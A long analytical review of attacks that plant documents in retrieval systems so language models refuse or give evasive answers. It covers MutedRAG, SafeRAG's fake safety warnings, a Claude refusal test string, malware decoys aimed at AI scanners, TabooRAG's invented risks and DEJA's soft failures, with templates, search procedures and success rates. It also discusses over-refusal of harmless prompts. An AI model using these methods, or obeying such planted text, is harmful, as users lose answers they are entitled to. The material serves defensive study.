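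Two of the defences that Suo and colleagues tried did not help. When they had GPT-4 reword each user's question before retrieval, the attack's black-box success rate on HotpotQA rose slightly, from 95% to 97%. A filter for exact duplicates removed nothing because every planted text opens with different words. A filter for shared passages might do better, since the texts all repeat the same cue. The attack was more vulnerable to detection by perplexity, because the planted texts scored visibly higher than ordinary documents. Suo and colleagues attributed this to the abrupt join between the question and the request.

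### A false warning about the other documents

A planted text can also trigger a model's caution without any forbidden request, by casting doubt on the documents around it. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark of attacks on RAG, calls this "white denial of service". The attacker writes a fake safety warning claiming that the retrieved material is badly distorted and that the safe course is to refuse.

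Liang and colleagues built the benchmark from Chinese news articles published in August and September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, wrote a question for each selected passage and picked out eight sentences that supported an answer. After checking the results by hand, the researchers kept 100 questions.

Liang and colleagues made the warnings from a fixed template with a separate part for each stage of the system. The template quotes the question in full so that the retriever selects the warning. It then demands that the warning stay in the material, in case the system filters documents after retrieval. The accusation and the order to refuse are meant for the generator. They reason that filters and models are less likely to discard a safety warning because it seems well-meant and important. They did not test the same order without the warning, so their results cannot confirm this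 explanation.

The next table shows the results by generator. The attack success rate counts replies that contain the order's refusal wording. The content score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well DeepSeek could tell true statements about the news from altered ones using only the reply.

| Generator | Attack success rate | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek | 83% | 0.21 |
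| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 14B | 71% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 7B | 43% | 0.26 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 0% | 0.51 |
| Baichuan 13B | 0% | 0.72 |

The two models on which the attack never worked are both small. Liang and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be more sensitive to this kind of attack. The attack may also have failed only because the small models were worse at following an instruction buried in a document.

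If 84% of GPT-4's replies had been bare refusals, the other 16% could hardly have raised its content score to 0.48, so some of the replies counted as successful attacks presumably mentioned the refusal or the warning and then gave at least part of the answer. Qwen 7B shows the opposite pattern, with fewer refusals but little content in its replies.

The attack was also easier here than in the MutedRAG experiments, because by default the generator received only two texts, the warning and one genuine document. In some tests the researchers inserted the warning after retrieval or after filtering, which an outsider who can only plant documents could not do. The warning worked best when they inserted it after filtering and worst when they put it in the corpus.

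One filter, a language model instructed to drop any text that did not help answer the question, made almost no difference. A compressor, which uses a model to summarise the useful parts of the retrieved texts, did much better because the summary tended to leave out the warning. However, summarising also lost details that the answers needed in the benchmark's noise task.

### A test string that stopped Claude

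Attackers have used refusal triggers outside the laboratory, though none of the reports below describes a blocker document planted in the corpus of a working RAG system. One trigger came from Anthropic, which gave programmers a fixed test string that made its Claude models refuse, so they could test how their applications handled a reply that broke off midway. Antivirus companies have long offered a harmless test file for a similar purpose.

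Anyone could copy the string into a document. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, demonstrated the effect with a file that Claude read, and listed RAG corpora, support tickets and wiki pages among the places an attacker might leave it. The string needed no cue to draw the model's attention and no plausible wording, so a retrieved document containing it would have been about as simple as a blocker can be.

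Anthropic warned developers that once the string triggered a refusal, refusals would continue until they removed the offending turn or cleared the conversation. If an application kept the retrieved text in its history and sent it again with each new message, one document could block the rest of the conversation. Anthropic had changed the behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette, and the string no longer works.

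The one first-hand account of somebody using the string against a running system comes from the targeted AI agent. In *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an agent called tom, built on Claude, wrote that someone had put the string on its Wikipedia talk page. Each time its scheduled program fetched the page, the session stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. Removing the Wikipedia task did not help at first because, the agent later reported, earlier runs had left the string in its stored context, which its operator had to clear. No independent source confirms the story, but the behaviour matches Anthropic's warning.

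### Decoys in malware

Malware provides firmer evidence. Security teams increasingly ask language models what the code in suspicious files does, and some malware authors now add text to make the model refuse. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported one such campaign in June 2026. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a technical analysis of a file with fake system instructions and weapons text in a comment at the top. A language model reads this comment, although the computer skips it when running the program.

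In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026), David Cohen of the software security company JFrog reports testing a related sample on several current models. Claude refused to analyse the file in every setup, including the chatbot, the programming interface and the coding agent. Gemini refused through its programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model all read the file to the end and pointed out both the malicious code and the decoy.

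Cohen attributes the split to separate guardrails, not to the models' ability. In the blocked cases, he saw a reply begin to describe the suspicious code before the safety layer replaced it with a refusal. This kind of classifier checks the whole input, so the decoy would also work at the end of the file. MutedRAG needs its cue because a model may ignore a forbidden request in a document. A classifier that screens the full prompt can fire whether or not the model follows the request, so training the model to disregard instructions in retrieved text would not prevent the refusal. A RAG system behind such a classifier might therefore be vulnerable to a simpler blocker than MutedRAG's.

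ESET's *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 report, also describes such a decoy in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The group placed a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon before code that installed further malware. ESET infers that the attackers expected an AI system among the target's defences, but gives no evidence that the decoy stopped one.

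A malware author has an easier task than someone attacking a RAG system. The scanner has to read the file it is checking, so the decoy doesn't have to outrank other documents, and no genuine sources containing the answer appear alongside it. The benefit to the attacker is much the same, though. Cohen warns that an automated pipeline may treat a missing answer as a clean result, so the refusal would let the malware through.

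Even so, success is far from certain. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 malware samples that Cisco's Talos research group had collected between January 2025 and July 2026, all containing text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers every kind of persuasion, including claims that a file is harmless, so the rate for refusal decoys alone could be higher or lower. Fetterman also notes that the text must be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it.

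## TabooRAG: invented risks that carry over to unseen models

TabooRAG, an attack by Li and colleagues, makes a user's harmless question look dangerous. The attacker plants a document that surrounds the question with an invented risk, such as a contamination scare or a court case, so that the generator treats an ordinary answer as harmful. The document contains no command and no forbidden request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, which would look out of place among hotel reviews and which a filter could search for.

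In one example, the question is who wrote Britney Spears's first hit. The planted document described a harassment campaign in which people used the songwriter's name to threaten targets, and the model declined to repeat the name. In another, the question is which tea brands are safe. The planted document described investigations into contaminated tea, and the model replied that it could not reliably name any brand.

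GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 test questions Li and colleagues attacked (85%) as far from any sensitive topic. The main exception was MS-MARCO, where about a third of the questions were closer to one, because people often search the web for health advice.

Li and colleagues think one document can work on many models because the models learn similar rules about when to refuse. Developers' safety policies tend to cover the same risks, such as physical harm, discrimination and legal trouble. Li and colleagues call this overlap alignment homogeneity. If they are right, an attacker who finds a document that makes one model refuse can expect others to refuse too. By contrast, the optimised blockers of Shafran and colleagues rarely worked on any model except the one they were made for.

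### Rehearsing on a private copy

The attacker never queries the target system, but tests documents on an imitation of it. One model writes the documents (GPT-5.2 in the main tests), and the attacker tries them on a surrogate generator (DeepSeek-V3.2), with an embedding model acting as the retriever.

For each question, the writer model first invents four short competing documents. Two contain direct evidence for an answer, which may be made up, and two discuss the topic without answering. All four stand in for the documents the real system will retrieve. Without them, the surrogate might decline because its prompt contained no answer, and the attacker could not tell whether the blocker works.

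The writer also reduces the question to a profile of its topic, the kind of answer it calls for and a few keywords. The attacker's program turns the profile into a vector and looks up the ten closest entries in a store of strategies that worked on earlier questions. The store starts empty, and a strategy enters it only after making the surrogate refuse. A strategy that worked on a question about a songwriter might be retrieved for a question about a film director. The writer can reuse a stored strategy or devise a new one based on physical harm, social bias or legal and compliance risk.

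It then drafts a document in the flat style of an encyclopedia or a legal notice. The draft repeats the question's wording, for the retriever's benefit, and includes specific details to make the invented risk believable. It has to pass a rank test before the surrogate sees it:

number of d in C with s(q, d) > s(q, b) < 3

Here C is the set of competing documents, b is the draft, q is the question and s is cosine similarity. The draft passes if no more than two of the four competitors score higher. If the competitors score 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78, a draft at 0.83 passes because only two are above it. A draft at 0.79 has three above it and goes back to the writer.

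A draft that passes goes to the surrogate along with the four competing documents. A judge model then checks whether the surrogate's reply gives any substantive answer. If it does, the draft has failed, and the writer tries again using the reply, its two latest drafts and the names of the strategies that have already failed. The writer gets up to 20 attempts. Questions for which every attempt fails get another round after the store has grown.

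This process takes an average of nine model calls and about 17,000 tokens per document, without querying the target. The search by Shafran and colleagues needed 3,913 calls, about 435 times as many.

For each question, TabooRAG makes one call for the competing documents, one for the profile and up to three for each draft, so nine calls allow only two or three full attempts. PoisonedRAG needs only three calls per question, and MutedRAG and SafeRAG's safety warning need none, because the attacker just fills in a template.

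The store of strategies contributes to the attack's success. When Li and colleagues gave other writer models a store that GPT-5.2 had built on HotpotQA, their success rates against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions rose by 8 to 14 percentage points. The order of the questions also matters, because each success changes the strategies available for the next question. Shuffling the questions raised the success rate on one target, Gemma-3-12B, from 64% to 76%, a much larger difference than between repeated runs in the original order, whose standard deviations were all below three points.

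### The older attacks on newer models

Li and colleagues retested five earlier attacks on nine models. They used 200 questions from each of three sets and, for each model, counted only questions that the model had answered before the attack. The five attacks were the optimised blocker, MutedRAG, the safety warning, PoisonedRAG and AuthChain. The last two were designed to plant false answers, which Li and colleagues replaced with refusals. AuthChain puts a chain of apparent evidence and signs of authority into a single document. Each attack planted one document per question, except PoisonedRAG, which planted five.

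The table gives the success rates on Natural Questions, averaged over five runs.

| Generator | Optimised blocker | MutedRAG | Safety warning | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | TabooRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7% | 74.8% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 61.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.4% | 8.7% | 38.4% | 39.4% | 40.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.9% | 19.7% | 43.1% | 51.4% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
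| Qwen3-32B | 26.8% | 7.5% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 29.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.8% | 13.1% | 38.0% | 40.9% | 24.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 35.2% | 45.6% | 27.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.7% | 19.5% | 37.6% | 44.3% | 27.5% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6% | 11.4% | 35.0% | 48.8% | 24.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 5.6% | 25.0% | 42.8% | 26.1% | 76.3% |

MutedRAG beats TabooRAG on Llama-3-8B, the oldest model tested, but succeeds on fewer than a fifth of the questions with every other model. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to newer models being better at distinguishing a user's instructions from those in a retrieved document. The optimised blocker also does much worse on most of the newer models, even though the attacker tuned it against each target. TabooRAG's documents had been tried beforehand on only one of the nine models, DeepSeek-V3.2.

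The retest leaves out a plain command telling the model to claim it has insufficient information, which was the most effective method on Natural Questions in the original study by Shafran and colleagues. An injection filter might well catch such a command, but the unfiltered comparison still lacks an obvious competing method.

The next table shows each attack's average over the nine models. For the last column, every new upload was screened before it entered the corpus by Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier from Meta that looks for prompt injection.

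| Attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA | All three | All three, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised blocker | 32.9% | 27.6% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 7.2% |
| MutedRAG | 19.5% | 13.7% | 20.9% | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| Safety warning | 37.1% | 18.2% | 95.0% | 50.1% | 3.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 43.7% | 31.6% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 25.2% |
| AuthChain | 31.1% | 34.8% | 57.2% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| TabooRAG | 68.3% | 57.5% | 72.9% | 66.2% | 62.1% |

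Before filtering, TabooRAG had the highest rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and question set. Most of its losses were on HotpotQA, where the safety warning had a higher rate on eight of the nine models. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the warning blocked 98.7% of the questions and TabooRAG blocked 61.1%. TabooRAG did better only on GPT-5.2, with 94.5% to the warning's 87.7%. Judging by the reported percentages, the GPT-5.2 comparison covers about 65 questions, because the model had failed to answer the rest without any attack.

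The same warning worked on 95% of HotpotQA questions but only 18% of MS-MARCO questions, and retrieval may explain the difference. On MS-MARCO, its success rate stayed between 18% and 21% across eight very different models, as would be expected if the retriever usually failed to return the warning but the models usually obeyed it when it was retrieved. Whatever the explanation, the HotpotQA result suggests that newer models don't reliably resist instructions in retrieved text, since the warning orders the generator to refuse and most of the models did.

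With the filter in place, the warning almost stopped working, and TabooRAG had the highest rate in all 27 combinations. It averaged 62.1%, compared with 37.1% for the next-best attack in each combination. The next-best attack was always PoisonedRAG or AuthChain, the two other attacks that use a language model to write their passages in ordinary prose. The test favors TabooRAG because its documents contain no instructions.

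### How well the documents transfer

TabooRAG's documents blocked more than 80% of the Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2 when Llama-3-8B was the surrogate. An attacker can therefore develop the documents on a small model that runs on a single graphics card and still block queries on a much stronger commercial one.

But GPT-5.2 had also written those documents. With Qwen3-32B as the writer and Llama-3-8B still the surrogate, the rate on GPT-5.2 fell to 62.0%. The main experiment shows a similar effect. The table below averages its results over the three question sets, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the surrogate.

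| Writer | Blocked on GPT-5.2 | Blocked on Qwen3-32B | Average over nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 67% | 64% |

Both models were easier to block with documents they had written themselves. The writer is told to consider its own safety behaviour when choosing a strategy, so each model may be best at finding its own weak points. Two models are too few to settle this, and the rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 also fell, from 78% to 67%, when Qwen3-32B wrote the documents instead. Still, TabooRAG's most striking figures, those for GPT-5.2, probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against a model they couldn't also use as the writer.

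The attack transfers well between models. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write a set of documents with each of nine models as the surrogate, then tested every set on all nine. On average, the documents blocked 66.5% of questions on the surrogate they were developed against and 63.0% on the other models.

The loss may be small partly because the surrogate has little influence on the documents. If most of them pass after two or three drafts, they have had little chance to become specialised to that model. Li and colleagues did not test documents written without the surrogate, so it isn't clear how much testing against it improves a good first draft.

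### Do the models share refusal criteria?

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues checked whether documents that block one model tend to block others too. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.25. When they shuffled the successful attacks on each model among the questions 10,000 times, keeping each model's attack success rate fixed, the average nearly always fell between −0.02 and 0.02.

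The overlap extends across developers. For each target model, Li and colleagues ranked the questions by how many models from other families each question's document had blocked. About 80% of the time, a question that was blocked on the target ranked above one that was not, compared with 50% for a random ranking. In a further analysis of 330 retrieved documents, one shared pattern accounted for 37% of the variation in results across the nine models. This pattern remained when they removed DeepSeek-V3.2, the surrogate, and when they kept only one model per family.

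Some documents block nearly every model and others block very few. Shared refusal criteria would produce that pattern, but so would several other factors, because all nine models read the same planted document beside the same genuine ones. If the genuine documents barely supported an answer, or the invented record was unusually convincing, every model would be easier to block whatever its safety training. Li and colleagues checked for shared vocabulary with a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the question and the planted document. It did no better than chance at identifying the successful attacks within each model and question set. But word counts are a poor measure of how convincing a document is, and the classifier did not cover the genuine documents.

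Successful attacks on MS-MARCO also used a similar mix of physical harm, social bias and compliance risk on every model tested. This is weaker evidence, because the same writer chose the type of risk to suit each question. If its first choice usually works, the mix reflects the writer's habits and the questions more than the target models.

Other studies have directly measured how much models agree about what to refuse, and the results vary by subject. On *FalseReject* (2025), a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. On *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests biology research prompts, the models hardly agreed. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the prompts, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none.

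Models also differ in how readily they refuse harmless prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found refusal rates on such prompts from 0.26% to 40.70%, with less variation within model families than between them. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and Qwen-2.5-7B only 0.80%. If TabooRAG worked mainly by pushing models over a refusal threshold, Llama-3-8B should be easier to block than the Qwen models. Yet TabooRAG averaged 59% on Llama-3-8B and 71% on Qwen3.5-35B. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different generations of Qwen, but the result is the opposite of what the threshold explanation predicts.

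Li and colleagues also replaced the target's default prompt with one that stressed safety and told the model to avoid harmful content. This is a rough test of whether the models were refusing on safety grounds, since the new prompt should then produce more refusals. On Natural Questions, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 81% on Llama-3-8B and from 64% to 75% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but fell from 69% to 57% on Qwen3.5-35B. The effect seems to be large for some models but to differ in direction, and the average across the nine models was 69%, against 68% with the default prompt.

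### Belief in detailed false records

A model might also refuse because it accepts the planted record as true. If naming a songwriter really did help people threaten her, declining would be reasonable. In the tea example, the model answered that it couldn't reliably name a safe brand, which sounds more like a sensible reading of bad evidence than a safety rule. On this account, the models share a tendency to accept specific, official-sounding text.

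Li and colleagues tested the importance of such details by removing them. The attack blocked 75.0% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2 with the details and 11.1% without them. However, the experiment also used a plausibility filter, a small classifier that rejected unconvincing documents before they entered the corpus. It let through 96.3% of the detailed documents but only 14.8% of the others, so the drop may reflect the filter rather than whether GPT-5.2 believed the documents.

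| Planted documents | Passed the filter | Blocked the answer | Blocked, as a share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 96.3% | 75.0% | 78% |
| No required writing style | 89.8% | 69.4% | 77% |
| No dates | 93.5% | 67.6% | 72% |
| No credibility details | 14.8% | 11.1% | 75% |

Documents without details worked about as often as the full version once they got past the filter. The drop to 11.1% therefore came much more from the filter rejecting documents than from how GPT-5.2 responded to them. However, going by the percentages, only about 16 documents without details got through, and those may have been unusually convincing, so the experiment doesn't rule out that removing details also affects GPT-5.2. Running it without the filter would have been more informative.

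AuthChain is a partial comparison because its documents support a refusal with evidence and authority but no invented risk. It blocked 41% of the questions on average, compared with TabooRAG's 66%. Authority alone may account for much of TabooRAG's effect, and the invented risk for the rest. However, TabooRAG also tests its drafts on a surrogate model that is given competing evidence, which could explain some of the gap. A better control would keep the rest of TabooRAG's procedure but replace the risk with a harmless reason to withhold the answer, such as a detailed notice that the relevant records contain errors and are awaiting correction.

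### What happens inside the models

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of a safety refusal in the models' internal activity. As a language model reads a prompt, it builds up a long vector of numbers at each token. Earlier research had found that this vector tends to shift in a consistent direction when a model is about to refuse. To find that direction, Li and colleagues compared prompts that a model refused with prompts that it answered:

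v = r/‖r‖ − c/‖c‖, rescaled to length 1

Here r is the average vector for refused prompts and c is the average for answered ones, both measured from the average for neutral prompts. The projection of a new prompt's vector onto v shows how far the model has moved towards refusing. Li and colleagues calibrated this score using 300 harmless and 100 harmful requests, so that a score of zero means the prompt resembles both groups equally.

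Li and colleagues ran the analysis on five open models. TabooRAG's documents moved many prompts past zero on all five. MutedRAG and the safety warning had a similarly large effect only on Llama-3-8B. On the more capable models, their scores moved towards those of harmless requests. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that models share refusal criteria.

However, the measurement does not cleanly separate one reason for refusing from another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare safety refusals with refusals based on missing knowledge. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained only on safety refusals also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with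 80% to 86% accuracy. A document that left the model unsure of the facts could therefore move it in much the same direction as one that made the question seem dangerous.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more separation between the directions for different types of refusal, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 across 11 sets of prompts. But pushing a model along any of these directions made it refuse more, at similar rates, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. So again, a single direction is a poor guide to why a model refuses. There is better evidence that different models represent refusal in similar ways. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a refusal direction that carried over between quite different architectures after a simple rotation. Even so, two models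 could share such a direction and refuse different requests.

The safety warning blocked answers to at least 97% of the HotpotQA questions on four of the five models in the analysis, including models on which its scores looked harmless. Apparently a model can decline to answer without moving far in the measured direction.

The most direct evidence for a safety refusal comes from the wording of the replies. The target's standing instructions were to say "I don't know" when it couldn't find an answer, and 212 of the blocked replies took that form. When Li and colleagues deleted the instruction and asked again, 206 of the 212 became explicit refusals. This makes a lack of information less likely as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the model was applying a safety rule or treating the false record as true, because a model that accepted the record could also refuse explicitly.

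The two explanations are compatible, and a blocker of this kind may work only if the model both accepts the record as true and treats the risk it describes as a reason to refuse. The difference matters more to a developer than to an attacker. Training a model to refuse less would help if its safety rules are too broad, but if the model accepts a forged record as true, refusing would still be a reasonable response to false information.

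### Models still to be tested

GPT-5.2 is the only closed commercial model among the nine targets. Li and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model and nothing from OpenAI after GPT-5.2. Some later models do over-refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject. On XSTest, an older and easier set, they refused less than 3%.

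In those tests the alarming words came from the user, whereas TabooRAG puts them in a retrieved document. A model could respond cautiously to such words from its user but discount them in retrieved text, which there is some reason to distrust. The large differences in RefusalBench also make it risky to predict one developer's results from another's.

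## DEJA: fluent replies that avoid the answer

TabooRAG and earlier attacks mostly make a system decline to answer, which a user or an automated monitor can notice. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the poisoning benchmark) introduces the Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack (DEJA), which plants one document per query to cause soft failures. In a soft failure, the generator writes a fluent reply that discusses the topic without answering the question.

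The DEJA paper illustrates the difference between hard and soft failures with a question about where the Eagles wrote "Hotel California". With clean documents, the system replies that Don Felder wrote it in a rented house on Malibu Beach. In a hard failure, it replies that it doesn't know because the context lacks the information. In a soft failure, it replies that the sources differ, that band members wrote the song in various places, and that the location is hard to pin down.

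Zhang and colleagues define a soft failure as a reply that reads well, offers relevant background, and dilutes any conclusion with ambiguity or competing alternatives that the attacker made up. They expect users to blame such replies on gaps in the corpus, which would delay the discovery of an attack.

Unlike a refusal, this kind of reply can be fact-checked. A user who opened the retrieved documents would find only one that mentions a dispute, so the statement that "the sources disagree" is false here.

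### Building the document

Like most blockers, a DEJA document starts with a copy of the query. A lead-in follows, which uses many words related to the query to help with retrieval and hints that the matter is complicated. The payload comes last and gives the generator a reason not to commit to an answer.

That reason follows one of six strategies. A helper model rates how naturally each one suits the question, and the attacker uses the highest-rated one in both the lead-in and the payload. The table shows how each strategy might affect the hotel assistant's reply.

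| Strategy | Possible reply about the hot water |
|---|---|
| Conflicting sources | Accounts of the hot water disagree, and none is clearly reliable |
| Matter of opinion | Guests have different ideas of what counts as hot |
| Procedural limits | Privacy rules restrict what the hotel can disclose about repairs |
| Complexity | It depends on the season, the floor and how full the hotel is |
| Incomplete records | Recent information is missing, so the picture may be out of date |
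| Missing context | It depends on when you plan to stay and when you shower |

Several of these replies fail here because four genuine reviews agree that the showers are cold. The same replies could be sensible for another hotel.

### Searching for a half-useful reply

DEJA improves the payload with an evolutionary search over a small population of texts. The search needs a finer measure than "answered" or "refused", so Zhang and colleagues introduced the Answer Utility Score (AUS). A judge model rates each reply from 1 to 5 according to whether it resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is useful information.

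| AUS | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Accurate, specific and concise answer |
| 4.0–4.9 | Answers the question with some unnecessary material |
| 3.6–3.9 | Relevant, but imprecise or missing important details |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: fluent and on topic, but avoids the key facts |
| 1.0–1.9 | Hard failure: a refusal or a report of insufficient information |

The search aims for a score of 3.0 and runs as follows:

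1. The helper model writes a starting population of five payloads.
2. The attacker tries each one on the target generator, and the judge scores the replies.
3. The helper revises the most successful payloads. It can edit the wording slightly, merge two payloads, try a new angle, or correct a payload using the judge's explanation of why it missed the target.
4. The attacker keeps the best five of the old and new payloads and repeats the process. The search stops when a reply scores within 0.1 of the target, or after ten generations.

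Payloads compete on a fitness score, calculated from the reply's AUS, u:

fitness = 1 / (D + 0.01), where D = |u − 3.0|, multiplied by 1.5 if u is above 3.5

Suppose one payload makes the hotel assistant give a reply that scores 4.0, and another produces a reply that scores 2.0. Both scores are one point from the target, but the first payload gets a fitness of 0.66 and the second 0.99. The first is penalised more because its reply still answers the traveller's question, which the attacker wants to prevent, while the second payload's reply does not.

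The search aims for a target usefulness score because minimising usefulness would favour outright refusals, which score lowest on the scale. With a target of 3.0, a refusal scored 1.0 has a fitness of 0.50, an evasive reply scored 2.8 has a fitness of 4.76, and a full answer scored 5.0 has a fitness of 0.33.

It is unclear whether the search includes the genuine documents. The published formula gives the generator only the attacker's text, but a diagram of the method shows a RAG system at that step. Without the genuine documents, the search would never test a payload against the evidence it has to overcome.

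The search took an average of three to five generations per document, or about two to three and a half minutes. Each generation tested five to ten payloads, so the search needed roughly 15 to 46 replies from the target, compared with thousands for the average optimised blocker. On a live system that reread its sources once a day, the attacker would need two to seven weeks. The search also used around 30,000 tokens per document, nearly twice as many as TabooRAG.

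### Results on Llama-2 and Mistral

Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA. They dropped any question on which the clean system's reply scored below 4.0, which removed 5 to 33 questions per set, depending on the retriever and generator. The clean system retrieved five documents and the attacked system six, so any extra failures can't be due to the planted document displacing a genuine one.

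The main tests used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B with the GTR-base retriever. DEJA's soft-failure rate ranged from 80% on HotpotQA to 98% on FiQA, both with Llama-2-7B. Hard failures stayed below 15% in every test and never occurred on FiQA. Soft-failure rates were similar with the Contriever retriever, at 85% to 98%.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted two older methods to produce evasive replies. The first injects an instruction for the generator to hedge, and the second uses PoisonedRAG with a single evasive passage written in one attempt. The table gives rates averaged over the three generators, with GTR-base as the retriever.

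| Attack | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEJA | 87% soft, 1% hard | 97% soft, 0% hard | 81% soft, 11% hard |
| Injected instruction | 51% soft, 23% hard | 79% soft, 13% hard | 38% soft, 59% hard |
| Adapted PoisonedRAG | 47% soft, 5% hard | 78% soft, 2% hard | 30% soft, 35% hard |

DEJA's advantage is largest when only soft failures count. On HotpotQA, the injected instruction prevented a useful answer slightly more often than DEJA did (97% against 92%), but most of its failures were refusals. An attacker who doesn't mind a visible refusal would gain little from DEJA's search on those questions. The gap was also modest on FiQA, where questions about personal finance invite caution anyway.

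The study also tests an adapted version of Shafran and colleagues' optimised blocker, which did much worse than DEJA. However, the blocker's reported rates all fit a sample of exactly 100 questions, whereas the other attacks' rates fit the smaller, filtered samples. The blocker's figures therefore seem to include questions that the clean system had already failed, so the comparison is not fair.

### Which parts matter

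To see what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time, using HotpotQA and Llama-2-7B.

| Version | GTR-base: soft | GTR-base: hard | Contriever: soft | Contriever: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEJA | 81% | 13% | 85% | 11% |
| No choice of strategy | 68% | 8% | 76% | 13% |
| No lead-in | 71% | 24% | 71% | 25% |
| No correction from the judge's explanation | 79% | 10% | 78% | 20% |
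| No evolutionary search | 73% | 12% | 74% | 16% |

Without the lead-in, hard failures roughly doubled. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt jump from the question to the evasive text, which they think makes the model refuse instead of hedge. With GTR-base, where 78 questions remained after filtering, the search raised the number of soft failures from 57 to 63. A first draft with a well-chosen strategy and a lead-in had already produced most of them.

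The adapted PoisonedRAG attack, which resembles DEJA without its lead-in or search, caused soft failures on only 29% of the same questions. Adding either the lead-in or the search seems to raise the rate to just over 70%, and adding both raises it to 81%. This comparison is rough because the two attacks used different instructions for writing the payload.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the copied query from the planted document. The retriever then put the document in the top five for 71% of the questions, down from 99%, but the soft-failure rate fell only to 74%. When they removed the lead-in as well, retrieval fell to 69%, but soft and hard failures together came to 82%. At least some of these replies must have failed when the planted document was not in the top five.

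Sixth place could account for part of the gap, since the attacked system passed six documents to the generator. Ordinary variation is another possible explanation. The study selected questions that the clean system had answered well, but it reports no second clean run. A small model such as Llama-2-7B might answer a HotpotQA question well once and vaguely the next time, even without an attack. A second clean run would show how many of the soft failures would have happened anyway.

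### Commercial and newer models

Zhang and colleagues kept their tests on commercial models small, citing access constraints. They took documents developed on one model and tried them unchanged on others. The table shows the soft-failure rates.

| Documents developed on | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 67% | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 73% | 45% |
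| The target model itself | 76% | 94% | 58% |

An attacker could therefore develop a document on a free model from 2023 and still get evasive replies from a commercial system about half to three quarters of the time. As with TabooRAG, documents that use ordinary prose to give the model a reason to hold back seem to transfer between models much better than the optimised blockers did. However, documents developed on Gemini worked on only 34% of questions with Claude.

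DEJA was also less effective on some newer open models. On HotpotQA, its soft-failure rate was 79% with Llama-3-8B, but 44% with Qwen2.5-7B and 41% with Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues rightly take these results as evidence that the attack survives more recent safety training, but the rates on the two Qwen models are about half the rate on Llama-2. None of the models tested is newer than 2025.

### One judge for the search and the results

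GPT-4.1 mini wrote the planted documents, scored replies to guide the search, and scored the final results. The search stopped when a reply scored close to 3.0, and the study counted a score between 2.0 and 3.5 as a success. Such a search can find documents that make the generator's replies less useful, but it can also find documents that lead to replies GPT-4.1 mini underrates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judge models that detect harmful replies against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' mistakes inflated the reported success of many attacks. Searching with a judge's feedback favors attacks that exploit such mistakes. This gives some reason for concern about DEJA, although the audit's error rates don't apply to it because the audited judges rated harm, not usefulness.

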